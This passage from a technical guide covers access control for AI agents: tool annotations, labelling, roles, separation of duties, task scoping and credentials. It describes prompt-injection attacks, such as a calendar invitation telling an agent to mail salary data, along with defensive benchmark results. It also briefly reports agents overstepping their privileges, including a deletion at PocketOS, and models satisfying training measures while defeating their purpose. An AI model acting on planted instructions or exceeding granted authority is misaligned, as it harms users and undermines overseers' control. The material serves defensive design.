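Often it is better to change the system than the default. If the shop turns on version history, `save_file` stops deleting anything and can move to "allow". `fetch_page` can also move to "allow" if it only works on the parcel carrier's tracking pages and builds the address from a tracking number instead of letting the agent write it. The defaults apply to one operation at a time, so they don't cover permissions that are dangerous only in combination. Whoever builds the roles has to deal with those.

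### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

The supplier of a tool often knows its effects best. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server (the program that offers the tools) can attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. The protocol's schema defines them as follows.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
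| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

The annotations default to their worst-case values, so a client, the part of the harness that communicates with servers, should treat a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. But Model Context Protocol reports that many servers omit them and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

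All four annotations are hints and may be inaccurate. The specification's revision of 28 July 2026 requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The schema states: "Clients should never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers." A malicious supplier can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised this problem during the original review, asking how a client could make use of a flag it can't trust. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, hints can inform decisions, such as when to show a warning, but anything that depends on an annotation being true belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

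Even accurate hints are too coarse to sort tools into the eight classes. `send_reply` and `publish_package` could both be annotated as not read-only, not destructive and open to the outside world, and `approve_refund` could have the same annotations as `write_reply`. The web fetch is more worrying because it is arguably read-only, and the Model Context Protocol gives skipping the confirmation dialog as an example of what a client might do with a read-only tool. A client that skipped the dialog without also checking `openWorldHint` would let the agent send data out in a URL without anyone's approval.

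The annotations also belong to the tool's definition, so `create_event` has the same annotations whether or not the event has guests. An interest group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is considering whether software should evaluate some annotations at run time instead.

The hints are a reasonable first guess for the inventory if the organisation runs the server itself. Someone at the organisation has to classify tools from any other server. Tool lists also change, and the protocol lets servers notify clients when they do. A new tool should stay on "deny" until someone has classified it.

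### How well can a model do the labelling?

An organisation with hundreds of tools may want a language model to label them. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested this while building SEAgent, a system that uses labels to decide which calls to block. Each tool gets five:

- object: local, external or physical
- action: read, write or execute
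- sensitivity: low, moderate or high
- privacy of the result: general or personal
- integrity of the result: trusted or unfiltered

Their "write" includes deletion, and their "execute" includes sending messages and making payments, so they have to use the sensitivity label to make many of the distinctions that the eight classes make here.

SEAgent records how information moves between tools and agents during a task. When the agent requests a new call, SEAgent looks for a path that matches one of its rules. The main rule against planted instructions covers any path from a tool A to a later tool B, and denies the call to B if

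A is external and unfiltered, and B writes or executes, and B's sensitivity is moderate or high

If no rule matches, the call goes ahead. A tool with a sensitivity label that is too low therefore escapes this rule.

To compare human and model labelling, Ji and colleagues gave the same descriptions of 80 tools to human annotators and to OpenAI's model o1. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

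κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two labellers agree on 90% of tools and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.8. The model and the humans agreed perfectly on object (κ = 1.00) and nearly as well on integrity (0.92), action (0.89) and privacy (0.87). Agreement was lowest on sensitivity (0.77). The overall figure of 0.95 is higher than the average of the five (0.89), probably because pooling labels of different kinds lowers the agreement expected by chance.

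Sensitivity is also the label that matters most, since all of SEAgent's published rules use it. In one disagreement, the human annotators rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could lead a user to a phishing site, while the model rated it low. Ji and colleagues conclude that people can adopt most of the model's labels after a review and minor corrections. That seems reasonable, provided reviewers spend most of their time on sensitivity. But the humans and the model could agree on a wrong label because they worked from the same descriptions. If a description left out that a tool also emails someone, both could miss it.

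### What SEAgent's results depend on

SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks of planted instructions when it used labels that people had checked. In AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.82% against an earlier defence, IsolateGPT. In the other benchmark, InjecAgent, some planted instructions came from a document database that the agent consulted. When IsolateGPT's central planner read these, between 42.98% and 54.55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm. SEAgent also raised fewer false alarms. On harmless tasks that needed two tools, it raised none, while IsolateGPT raised them in 18.31% of cases.

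The protection made tool calls less accurate in a separate test with SEAgent's memory component switched on. The rate of correct calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% overall, and from 74.39% to 50.00% on tasks with two tools. Ji and colleagues report no noticeable loss of usability, which is hard to reconcile with the two-tool result.

The perfect score also depends on the assumptions that the labels are right and that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. The experiments don't show how many attacks would succeed if some labels were wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' results, ordinary inconvenience led to more oversteps than planted instructions did, which contradicts the second assumption. SEAgent may still block some of the oversteps caused by inconvenience, but its evaluation didn't test for them.

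Labels can become less accurate when people change them to stop false alarms. SEAgent's two false alarms both occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted, which would end the alarms but also exempt a source that almost anyone can edit from the rule against planted instructions.

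A support desk would have the same problem on every ticket. Tickets contain text from outside, so with `read_ticket` labelled external and unfiltered, the rule would always deny `update_address`. SEAgent also lets a rule ask the user instead of denying the call, which is better here.

Another of its rules denies `send_email` after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. The rule names only that tool, so it would not block a calendar invitation with the same data in its description. A rule for the whole send class would block both, as long as whoever sorted the tools noticed that the calendar also sends mail.

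### Effect contracts

To catch such cases, a label needs a fuller description behind it. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the resources an operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and what it may change in outside systems. A contract for `create_event` might read:

- accesses: Ana's calendar, and the free and busy times of any colleagues she invites
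- changes: one event in Ana's calendar
- sends: the title, description, time and guest list
- recipients: every address in the guest field
- later effects: a reminder email the day before
- uncertain: whether the video-call provider also receives the guest list

The contract then determines the classes. This contract includes a write, a send and possibly an external call. An enforcement point could compare the contract with the task grant before each call and block invitations to anyone but the customer on the ticket.

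A contract that lists too many effects will make the check block permitted work, and one that omits an effect will let unauthorised actions through. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining analysis of the tool's code, records of past runs and the developer's own description. For an outside service whose code nobody can inspect, they suggest doing trial runs in an isolated environment and tracking what data leaves it. To test the calendar, Ana's administrator could invite an address she controls and see what arrives, including the reminder a day later.

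Contracts also go out of date. A supplier can start forwarding data to another company without changing a tool's name or arguments, and the protocol's notice about changed tool lists might not reveal this. As a direction for research, Zhou and Zhang propose comparing code, specifications and network traffic between versions and flagging any new recipient for review. Until such a method is ready, an administrator can at least repeat her trial runs after each update, starting with the operations that run without approval.

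## Building roles from the action classes

Once an administrator has sorted the agent's operations, she can build its role by starting with an empty one and adding permissions one at a time, or by copying an existing role, such as Ana's, and removing whatever looks dangerous. Starting empty is safer because her mistakes are easier to notice. If she forgets to add a permission, the agent gets stuck and somebody complains, whereas a permission she forgot to remove may go unnoticed until the agent uses it.

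### Starting from an empty role

To build the role, she takes each system the agent works with and asks which of the eight action classes the agent's tasks need there. The support desk has four systems (tickets, mail, customer records and refunds), so there are 32 possible permissions, and most should be left out. To handle ticket 4471, where the customer paid twice, the agent needs five permissions: to read the ticket, the customer's record and the payment, and to write a draft reply and a refund request.

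Building a role class by class prevents a common problem, which is vagueness about what the agent may do. In WSO2's *Access control for agents*, a guide to the company's identity software, the example role "AI Customer Support Agent" may include access to customer databases, knowledge bases and ticket systems. This description names systems but not action classes, so it fits both an agent that reads customer records and one that deletes them. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends building roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", with separate roles or tools for reading and writing. It also describes how a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick, then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than it intended.

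There is often no single smallest set of permissions that is sufficient for a task, so the rule "add only what the task needs" can leave more than one choice. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this against Microsoft's and Google's tables of the permissions that authorise each operation. To read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use either of two permissions. One authorises 286 methods in 10 services, including some that write, while the other is Google's read-only credential but authorises 565 methods in 27 services. Neither contains the other, so which counts as smaller depends on whether the organisation worries more about changes or about exposure.

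Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had no single minimal set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of Google's. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the figures don't show how often a working agent encounters this problem. When six frontier models chose from lists of sufficient permissions, they picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures: operations allowed, writes allowed, services reached and administrative power. A person should therefore see the alternatives before choosing one.

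### Pairs that should not meet in one role

The eight action classes form 28 pairs. In 17 of these, the two classes can usually share a role, although individual operations may still need approval. The other 11 pairs need a rule.

| Pairs | What can go wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| approve with write, send, publish, deploy, delete or external call (6 pairs) | A principal confirms its own action | Never in one role for the same kind of item |
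| read with send, publish or external call (3 pairs) | Confidential data leaves the organisation | No release after reading confidential data, except through a separate check |
| write with deploy (1 pair) | A faulty change goes live before anyone else sees it | Separate roles, or an approval in between |
| deploy with external call (1 pair) | Code fetched from outside goes live | Fetch only from sources the organisation has vetted |

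Accountants have traditionally kept the permissions to write and approve separate. If one role can both create a refund request and approve it, the records still show an approval, but it is no longer an independent check. Combining approve and deploy creates the same problem for software, since whoever releases a version could also sign it off. Whether two permissions conflict depends on the items they cover. A role can safely write notes on tickets and approve refunds as long as the notes don't affect the refunds.

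It is reasonable to let a support-desk agent read records or send messages, but an agent with both permissions can disclose any record it can read. An agent that can read records and call outside services can also disclose them, and those disclosures are harder to see.

An agent that can delete both data and its backups can cause a permanent loss. This conflict isn't among the 28 pairs because both permissions belong to the same class. Deletion is tolerable mainly because the data can be restored from a backup, so different principals should hold the two permissions, and no agent should be able to delete backups. Letting an agent delete the log of its own actions creates a similar conflict. To find such conflicts, the administrator has to compare the resources each permission covers as well as its class.

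### A static and a dynamic constraint

The refund conflict suits the static form of separation of duties, in which the system refuses the assignment itself. No single role may contain both permissions:

for every role r, not both (write refund request, r) ∈ PA and (approve refund request, r) ∈ PA

That still allows someone to hold two roles with one permission each, so the shop adds the pair

(rs, n) = ({Refund Requester, Refund Approver}, 2)

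and no principal can then hold both. This has a consequence for Ana. If the agent is to request refunds on her behalf, she needs to be a Refund Requester herself, so she has to give up the Refund Approver role she has held until now. Omar, her supervisor, takes it over. The shop also reserves that role for people, because two instances of one agent under separate names would satisfy the formula.

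The standard dynamic form, which lets a principal hold both roles but not use them at once, does not resolve the conflict between reading and sending for an agent. It works for a cashier who becomes supervisor because she closes her drawer and leaves the cash behind. An agent that switches from Record Reader to Mail Sender also satisfies the constraint, since only one role is active, but it still has the customer's record in its context.

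The check therefore has to look at what the session has already done. Let H be the actions so far in the session and X the set of forbidden pairs. The system denies a new action a if

there is an action b in H such that {a, b} ∈ X

If X contains the pair {read confidential, send outside}, a session that reads anything confidential can no longer send mail outside the organisation, whatever roles it switches on later.

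Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, built and tested a system around this idea. The tests inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results did not depend on whether a model fell for the attack. In all four AgentDojo settings, data theft succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the system and in none with it. The system also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent. However, it reduced useful work completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

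The guarantee holds only if X lists every dangerous combination and the system admits actions one at a time, because two simultaneous calls could each pass the check before either was recorded in the history. Muruaga also assumes that an attacker can't work across sessions. Stopping an agent that saves a record in a draft today and mails the draft tomorrow would require another rule, such as a confidentiality label on the draft.

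On a support desk, the rule also stops the agent from doing its job, because the agent reads the customer's record before nearly every reply. Removing the pair from X would bring back the original danger. The shop can instead move sending to a principal that never reads customer records, as the role matrix below does.

### When the agent acts for a user

A role limits what the agent may do for anyone. When it works for Ana, three other limits apply as well, and a call has to satisfy all of them:

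effective authority = U ∩ R ∩ T ∩ O

U is the user's own permissions, R the agent's role, T the task grant and O what the organisation's policy allows in this case. Suppose that Ana gives the agent ticket 4471 with these sets:

- U = {`read_ticket`, `add_note`, `find_customer`, `write_reply`, `send_reply`, `request_refund`}
- R = {`read_ticket`, `add_note`, `find_customer`, `write_reply`, `request_refund`, `request_address`}
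- T = {`read_ticket`, `find_customer`, `write_reply`, `request_refund`}
- O = {`read_ticket`, `add_note`, `find_customer`, `write_reply`, `send_reply`, `request_address`}

U ∩ R removes `send_reply`, which Ana has but the agent's role doesn't, and `request_address`, which the role includes for the sake of senior clerks but Ana lacks. The task grant removes `add_note`. Policy removes `request_refund`, because this customer's account is under a fraud review and the shop doesn't let agents request refunds on such accounts. The agent is left with

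{`read_ticket`, `find_customer`, `write_reply`}

so it can draft an apology, but a person has to start the refund.

Each name stands for a set of possible calls. In R, `find_customer` covers all 40,000 customers, but in T it covers only the one on the ticket. The intersection has to compare calls, because if it compares only names, the agent can still look up every customer. Prohibitions combine by union instead. When authority passes from user to agent to subordinate agent in Muruaga's system, the permitted resources and actions intersect at each step while the forbidden pairs accumulate, so a subordinate agent can't remove a restriction.

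An organisation doesn't need special software to start applying the rule. *Task based authorization*, a guide from the open-source authorisation system OpenFGA, has the application check separately that the user has access to the resource and that the task has permission for the action. These two checks cover U and T, and the role and the policy add two more.

Many installations skip all this and let the agent log in as the user. The effective authority is then U. If the shop's policy applies only to accounts identified as agents, the agent could send the reply, add notes and request the refund on ticket 4471 despite the fraud review. It could also use whatever else Ana's login opens, such as her calendar or the staff directory. If Ana were still a Refund Approver, the agent could approve its own request. The static constraint wouldn't prevent this, because it would be applied only to Ana,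 whose role is permitted. Any authority Ana gained, for example by being promoted to manage the desk, would also pass to the agent without anyone deciding that it should. In an emergency, the shop couldn't shut the agent out without locking Ana out as well.

Giving the agent a powerful account of its own and ignoring U causes the opposite failure. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks between agents in companies, gives an example. An employee asks a question of an assistant that can search only a public directory. The assistant can't answer it, so it passes the request to a specialist agent that can read full personnel, finance or security records. The employee is allowed to see only the public fields, but unless the request includes her identity and limits, the specialist has no basis for leaving out the rest. It then gives her data she isn't allowed to see, even though it is acting within its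 own role.

### The support desk's role matrix

The matrix splits each operation marked "approve" in the earlier list into three permissions, each held by a different role. The agent may request the action, a human reviewer may approve it, and an executing service may carry it out. The service is a small conventional program with no language model.

| System and operation | Class | Agent | Human reviewer | Executing service |
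|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets: read | read | the assigned ticket | tickets under review | no |
| Tickets: add an internal note | write | the assigned ticket | no | no |
| Tickets: mark as resolved, which mails a survey | write, send | no | no | after an approved reply has gone out |
| Mail: save a draft reply | write | for the assigned ticket | no | no |
| Mail: approve a reply | approve | no | yes | no |
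| Mail: send a reply | send | no | no | the approved text, to the address on the ticket |
| Customer records: read | read | the customer on the ticket | the customer under review | no |
| Customer records: request a new address | write | the customer on the ticket | no | no |
| Customer records: approve a new address | approve | no | yes | no |
| Customer records: change the address | write | no | no | the approved address only |
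| Refunds: read the payment | read | the order on the ticket | the order under review | the approved order |
| Refunds: request a refund | write | up to the amount paid | no | no |
| Refunds: approve a refund | approve | no | yes | no |
| Refunds: pay | write, external call | no | no | once for each approved request |
| All systems: publish, deploy, delete, bulk export, change roles | various | no | no | no |

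The agent has seven permissions, all to read or write. It can propose anything the job calls for, but no combination of its permissions lets it send a message to a customer or move money out of the shop. If a planted instruction takes over the agent completely, the result is a bad draft or request in front of a reviewer. This is still a risk because reviewers sometimes approve bad requests.

The reviewer can read and approve but not write, so she can't alter a refund request and then approve her own version. This may be too strict for ordinary replies, since correcting a typo in a draft is quicker than sending it back. Ana can't hold the reviewer role while the agent requests refunds for her, because the role includes refund approval. If the shop wants her to approve her agent's replies, it can move mail approval into a separate role.

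The executing service can write, send and make an external call, which looks like the most dangerous combination of permissions in the table. This is acceptable because the service takes no instructions. It receives the number of an approved item, fetches the approved text or amount and performs one fixed operation, so a sentence in a customer's letter can't redirect it. Replacing the service with a second language model, perhaps to "polish" the text before sending, would remove most of this protection.

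### Asking and approving in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells an agent built on a similar division. Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates faults in systems running on Microsoft's cloud and can repair them. Its documentation describes three roles for its users.

| Role | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| SRE Agent Reader | view conversations, logs and incidents | chat with the agent or request actions |
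| SRE Agent Standard User | chat, run diagnostics, request actions | approve actions, delete resources, change connectors |
| SRE Agent Administrator | approve actions, manage connectors, delete resources | no restriction listed |

In the documented example, an engineer with the Standard User role tells the agent to fix a configuration problem. The agent drafts a plan but can't execute it until a manager with the Administrator role reviews and approves it. The agent then makes the change with its own managed identity, a credential that the cloud platform manages. It makes sense for someone else to approve the plan because an engineer trying to clear a fault in the middle of the night is often the person least inclined to question a quick fix.

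The roles don't guarantee that different people request and approve a change, though. An Administrator has full use of the chat and can also approve actions, so she can approve her own request. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an Administrator, and in a small team that may be the person who uses it most. A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks before acting. The agent also performs the approved action itself, so its identity needs permission to make the change, whereas the support agent never has permission to send or pay. Microsoft's arrangement may be the only practical one for infrastructure repairs, where nobody can write a fixed program for every possible fix. But it makes the approval check more important, because the agent's permissions wouldn't block the change if that check failed.

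### One agent that switches roles by stage

A single agent can also take a different role at each stage of a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a strict form of this called plan-then-execute. A planner, which may need no tools, writes the full list of steps before the agent reads any outside data. An executor then carries out the steps, with access only to the tool each step needs. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the executor has no mail tool while it is calculating, so nothing it reads at that stage can make it send a message.

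The guide adds roles that limit which tools an agent can use, whatever its task. An agent with the role DataReader could never use a write or communication tool, even if a faulty plan assigned it one. Del Rosario and colleagues present this as a proposal, since frameworks such as CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building groups of agents, limited tools by task but had no roles of this kind. In CrewAI, a task's tool list overrides the agent's, but if a developer forgets to give a task a list, the task inherits all of the agent's tools rather than starting with none.

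The guide gives working code but doesn't measure how well the design works. Its main protection, a plan fixed before any untrusted text arrives, is also a poor fit for a support desk, because the ticket is itself untrusted and nobody can plan the work without knowing what the customer wants. The shop could get part of the benefit by having Ana choose between a few fixed plans, such as "double payment" or "lost parcel". Even then, a sentence planted by a customer couldn't add or reorder steps, but it could still end up in the draft.

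For temporary roles, Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable, activating extra privileges only for the length of a workflow, and then automatically returning the agent to its minimum privileges. Its reason is that temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent in practice.

### Several agents with one role each

Splitting the work between agents solves the problem of leftover context. If one agent reads customer records and another searches the web, their contexts are separate, so the second agent has no record to leak unless the first passes it one.

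The handoffs become the weak point, as in the case of the employee and the specialist agent. Agents can also exceed a limit together while each stays within its own. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one, and the user ends up with two items. The same could happen at the support desk if two agents each request a refund for order 4471's double payment, so the limit of "up to the amount paid" has to apply to the order and not to each agent. Someone also has to review the agents' permissions together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats this as a design-stage question and examines how permissions held by several agents may combine across departments and security domains.

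*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a main agent to decide what each of its subordinate agents could access. In one test case, the main agent had to judge whether a reported boundary change was justified. It delegated satellite images to one subordinate, survey measurements to another and the legal description to a third. The trained model gave each subordinate a narrower set of tools and folders than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. This result is encouraging, but a model that assigns permissions can be wrong or manipulated, so it should only divide up a role that people have set.

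### A fixed role narrowed for each task

For most organisations, the simplest arrangement is to give one agent a fixed role and allow each task only some of that role's permissions. To choose those permissions, researchers have tried both calculation and language models.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate it. Their system starts the agent with no permissions and works with OAuth scopes, the named bundles of operations that many online services use to limit an access token. If every operation in one scope also appears in another, MiniScope places the first below the second in a hierarchy. The agent submits a plan, and a solver picks the cheapest set of scopes that covers it:

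minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, with at least one chosen scope covering each call in the plan

Here x_v is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if not, and cost(v) depends on how many operations the scope allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately wouldn't always give the best result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorised through more than one branch of the hierarchy. Once the solver has chosen the scopes, the user sees which ones are missing and can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.

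MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time in tests on made-up requests for ten real applications. Language models asked to choose the scopes themselves did worse than MiniScope, with proprietary models finding the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 methods when it needed only 32. The extra methods included changing and deleting mail, although the product advertised only reading. These settings date from 2025 and may have changed.

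Over three simulated months of Gmail use, users had to confirm something in 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope doesn't restrict what an agent does within a scope it has been given, so an agent with permission to send mail can send it to anyone. Where no single set of scopes is smallest, the solver's choice depends on the formula it minimises. For the BigQuery task, a formula that counts methods would favour the scope with 286 methods, which is the one that allows writing.

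*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to decide which permissions an agent gets. A trusted intermediary records the user's original request before the agent sees it and passes it to the authorisation server. When the agent asks for scopes, a separate model on the server compares each one with the request and grants only those that fit. For example, an agent told to list search services can't add permission to list every subscription.

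The researchers built tasks from 352 tools on 12 public servers, with one to three tools per task. They mixed in requests for wrong tools, most of which were on the same server as the right ones. The matching model was GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

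Recall is the share of needed tools that the model granted, so on tasks that needed three tools, it refused 43% of them. One missing tool can stop the whole task. If the three decisions were independent, the model would grant all three tools in 0.57³, or about 19%, of tasks and refuse at least one in the other 81%. El Helou and colleagues report a similar combined false-negative rate of up to 0.78. Recall with three tools was 0.86 on a public dataset with more explicit task steps, so much of the difficulty is working out what a loosely worded request involves. Ticket 4471 needs five permissions, but the request "deal with ticket 4471" gives a matcher almost no information about which ones.

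Later work is more promising. *CAPMAS* (2026) trained a small model to predict the whole bundle of permissions from a request, and reports that the model got about 91% of bundles exactly right, taking 17 milliseconds for each. The model had seen descriptions of all the available operations in training and only the users' requests were new, which is realistic for a company that knows its own systems. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because *CAPMAS* also used a second dataset and a different test.

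### Are roles too coarse for agents?

Several researchers doubt that fixed permissions can describe an agent's task at all. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer a quarter of her balance from one bank to another. The amount depends on her balance, which the agent has yet to look up, so no scope defined in advance can express it. She has to grant permission to make transfers in general, which is much broader than her request. Surapani and colleagues make a similar complaint about the scope `files.read`, which doesn't specify why the agent is reading, which documents are relevant or when the task is over.

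They are right about what a role can express, but making roles as precise as tasks would defeat the purpose of having roles. At 400 tickets a day, a role for every ticket comes to 146,000 roles a year. Reusing roles for tickets of the same type could still leave too many, because the agent's seven permissions alone allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, before anyone specifies a customer or an amount, and each further permission doubles the number. Nobody could review such a list, so an administrator looking for a dangerous role would probably miss it.

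The better approach is to divide permissions as described earlier for attribute-based rules. The role sets the maximum permissions, which people can review, and task rules narrow them for each ticket and expire with it. For the bank transfer, the role allows transfers between the user's own accounts up to a limit, and a task rule calculates a quarter of the balance and compares it with the amount in the call.

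Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes this combination, with role ceilings, a classifier that estimates what each task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations. The evidence so far is a set of 600 invented office tasks labelled with 15 permissions. Revising the tasks and the company policy together cut violations of the role ceilings from 46 to 3. This helps find ceilings that don't match the work but, as Noyan points out, doesn't prove that the architecture performs well.

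This division works only if the harm an agent could do with its whole role is tolerable. Task rules will sometimes fail, as the matching results show, and the agent can then use every permission in its role. An administrator can test a role by assuming that every task rule has failed and asking what the agent could do in an hour. The support agent could read all 40,000 customer records and fill the review queue with nonsense, but it couldn't mail any records to anyone. A role copied from Ana's account would fail this test because it would let the agent call `send_reply`.

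## Credentials and the point where each call is checked

The support desk's role matrix gives the agent no permission to send mail, but a program has to enforce that by checking each `send_reply` request against the agent's role and refusing it. Security engineers call the place where this happens an enforcement point. Its position determines what information the program has when it decides and which calls bypass it.

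### Four places for the check

An organisation can put its rules in the prompt, the harness, a gateway between the agent and its tools, or the service itself, which applies them through the credentials it accepts.

| Place | Information available | What it can stop | What goes round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything in the model's context | Nothing, though it makes some calls less likely | Planted instructions, lost context, ordinary mistakes |
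| Harness | The task, the tool, its arguments and earlier calls | Any call that passes through the harness | A script or subordinate agent that contacts the service directly |
| Gateway | The request and the details in its token | Any call sent through the gateway, from any agent | Another route to the service, such as a program with its own key |
| Service | The credential, the operation and the record itself | Any call that the credential doesn't cover | A second, broader credential |

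Summer Yue's instruction to her agent was a check of the first kind. Surapani and colleagues accept that prompts and safety training are useful because they reduce the number of bad calls that reach the real check. But a model only probably complies, nobody can prove it will comply for every input, and its compliance leaves no record of a decision. They also note that training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and that models sometimes satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. They therefore want the boundary placed outside the trained model.

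The comparison covers six positions because it divides the harness into more parts and includes the sandbox, which limits files, processes and network connections on the agent's machine. A sandbox can block a command that wipes a disk, but it can't determine whether the user wanted an email sent.

A constructed case shows how much it matters where a call is checked. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the text of one invitation asks for her salary details to be mailed to an outside address. The agent first requests the salary from the personnel system and then tries to send the email. If the harness records where each piece of text came from, a check there can refuse both calls without recognising the text as an attack, because the user granted only calendar reading and the request came from an untrusted invitation.

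A check built into the mail tool has less information. It can block outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this message from one the user asked for. A gateway in front of the mail service receives a valid token and an outside address, so without further details it has to refuse all outside mail or let this message through. The mail service has the same problem, but only the service can still refuse a call from a subordinate agent that bypasses the harness.

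So the checks that use the most information about the task are the easiest to bypass, and Surapani and colleagues recommend using several layers. An organisation that can't build them all at once should probably begin with the service's credential. If the support agent's mail credential can save drafts but not send them, a bug in the harness can't cause a message to be sent. The finer rules, such as which customer the agent may look up, can then go in the harness or gateway.

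### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

Giving the agent its own account avoids the problems of a borrowed login, but it can obscure the fact that Ana requested the work. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, for example, each agent runs under a service role. Surapani and colleagues note that the platform can attribute every call to that role, but the credential doesn't identify the person who requested the work. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

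A credential can name both the agent and the user it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this with OAuth 2.0, the standard behind screens that ask users whether an app may see their calendar. When the user agrees, an authorisation server issues a token to the app, and the calendar service accepts the token instead of the user's password. The OpenID Connect extension adds a token that identifies the user.

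Under the proposal, Ana would log in with her identity provider, register the agent there and then authorise it. A service would receive three linked tokens:

- a user ID token, which identifies Ana
- an agent ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits
- a delegation token, which Ana signs and which refers to the other two

The delegation token can also contain the limits of the task, an expiry time and an address where the service can check whether Ana has revoked the token. The help desk can then confirm that this user authorised this agent, and apply different rules to the agent than to Ana. The signature proves that someone with Ana's key delegated some authority, but not that she wanted the particular call the agent later made.

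Published OAuth standards already cover parts of this. Token Exchange lets a service obtain a token to act on someone's behalf at another service, and Rich Authorization Requests let a token carry structured details of a transaction instead of only a scope name. Neither provides a common vocabulary for describing an agent's task. A draft called AIMS covers more of the problem, including how to preserve the user's context when one agent delegates to another. According to Surapani and colleagues, it was still an individual submission in August 2026, not backed by a standards working group. OAuth 2.1, which consolidates good practice from the older version, was also still a draft.

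The Model Context Protocol builds its authorisation on OAuth 2.1. Its revision of 28 July 2026 requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token, so that a token for the ticket server isn't valid for the mail server. In the revision's "step-up" procedure, the client starts with a narrow scope, and if a call needs more, the server returns an error and the client can request the wider scope. This suits agents well because their needs emerge as they work. But the specification covers only the connection between client and server. The token doesn't identify the human sponsor or the task, and the specification doesn't require an agent to pass on less authority than it received.

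NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper in 2026 that lists authentication, governance and proof of who did what as gaps, and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. A concept paper sets no requirements, so an organisation that builds agent credentials now has to combine existing parts and expect to change them.

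### Short-lived tokens and credentials the agent never holds

Many agents still use API keys, long strings that work for anyone who has them. If a key is in a file the agent can read, the agent can use it in a script and bypass the harness and the gateway. An overly broad token of this kind contributed to the deletion at PocketOS.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a leaked or misused credential works, but they expire at a set time, not when the task ends. A token may therefore expire halfway through a long task or outlast a short one. If Ana closes ticket 4471 after five minutes, a one-hour token gives the agent another 55 minutes of access to the customer's record, so the system should withdraw the token when the task finishes. Surapani and colleagues would also withdraw it if someone cancels the task, the model or prompt changes, or the system detects planted instructions. Zhou and Zhang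 explain that withdrawal blocks new calls but doesn't cancel a request the service has already accepted or retrieve data someone has already received.

An agent also needs a credential to request its first token. If that starting credential gives access to everything, short-lived tokens add little protection. Surapani and colleagues suggest using the starting credential only to prove which program is running, and giving the agent authority to act after a check of the user, the policy and the proposed call.

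A stronger arrangement keeps service credentials away from the agent. The agent asks an intermediary to save a draft on ticket 4471. The intermediary checks the request, adds the credential, calls the help desk and returns only the result. The model can't reveal a key that was never in its context, and a script it writes can't use the key either. MiniScope, the scope solver described earlier, handles credentials this way. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a protocol in which the user approves a standard description of one operation and the credential custodian carries out only the operation that matches it.

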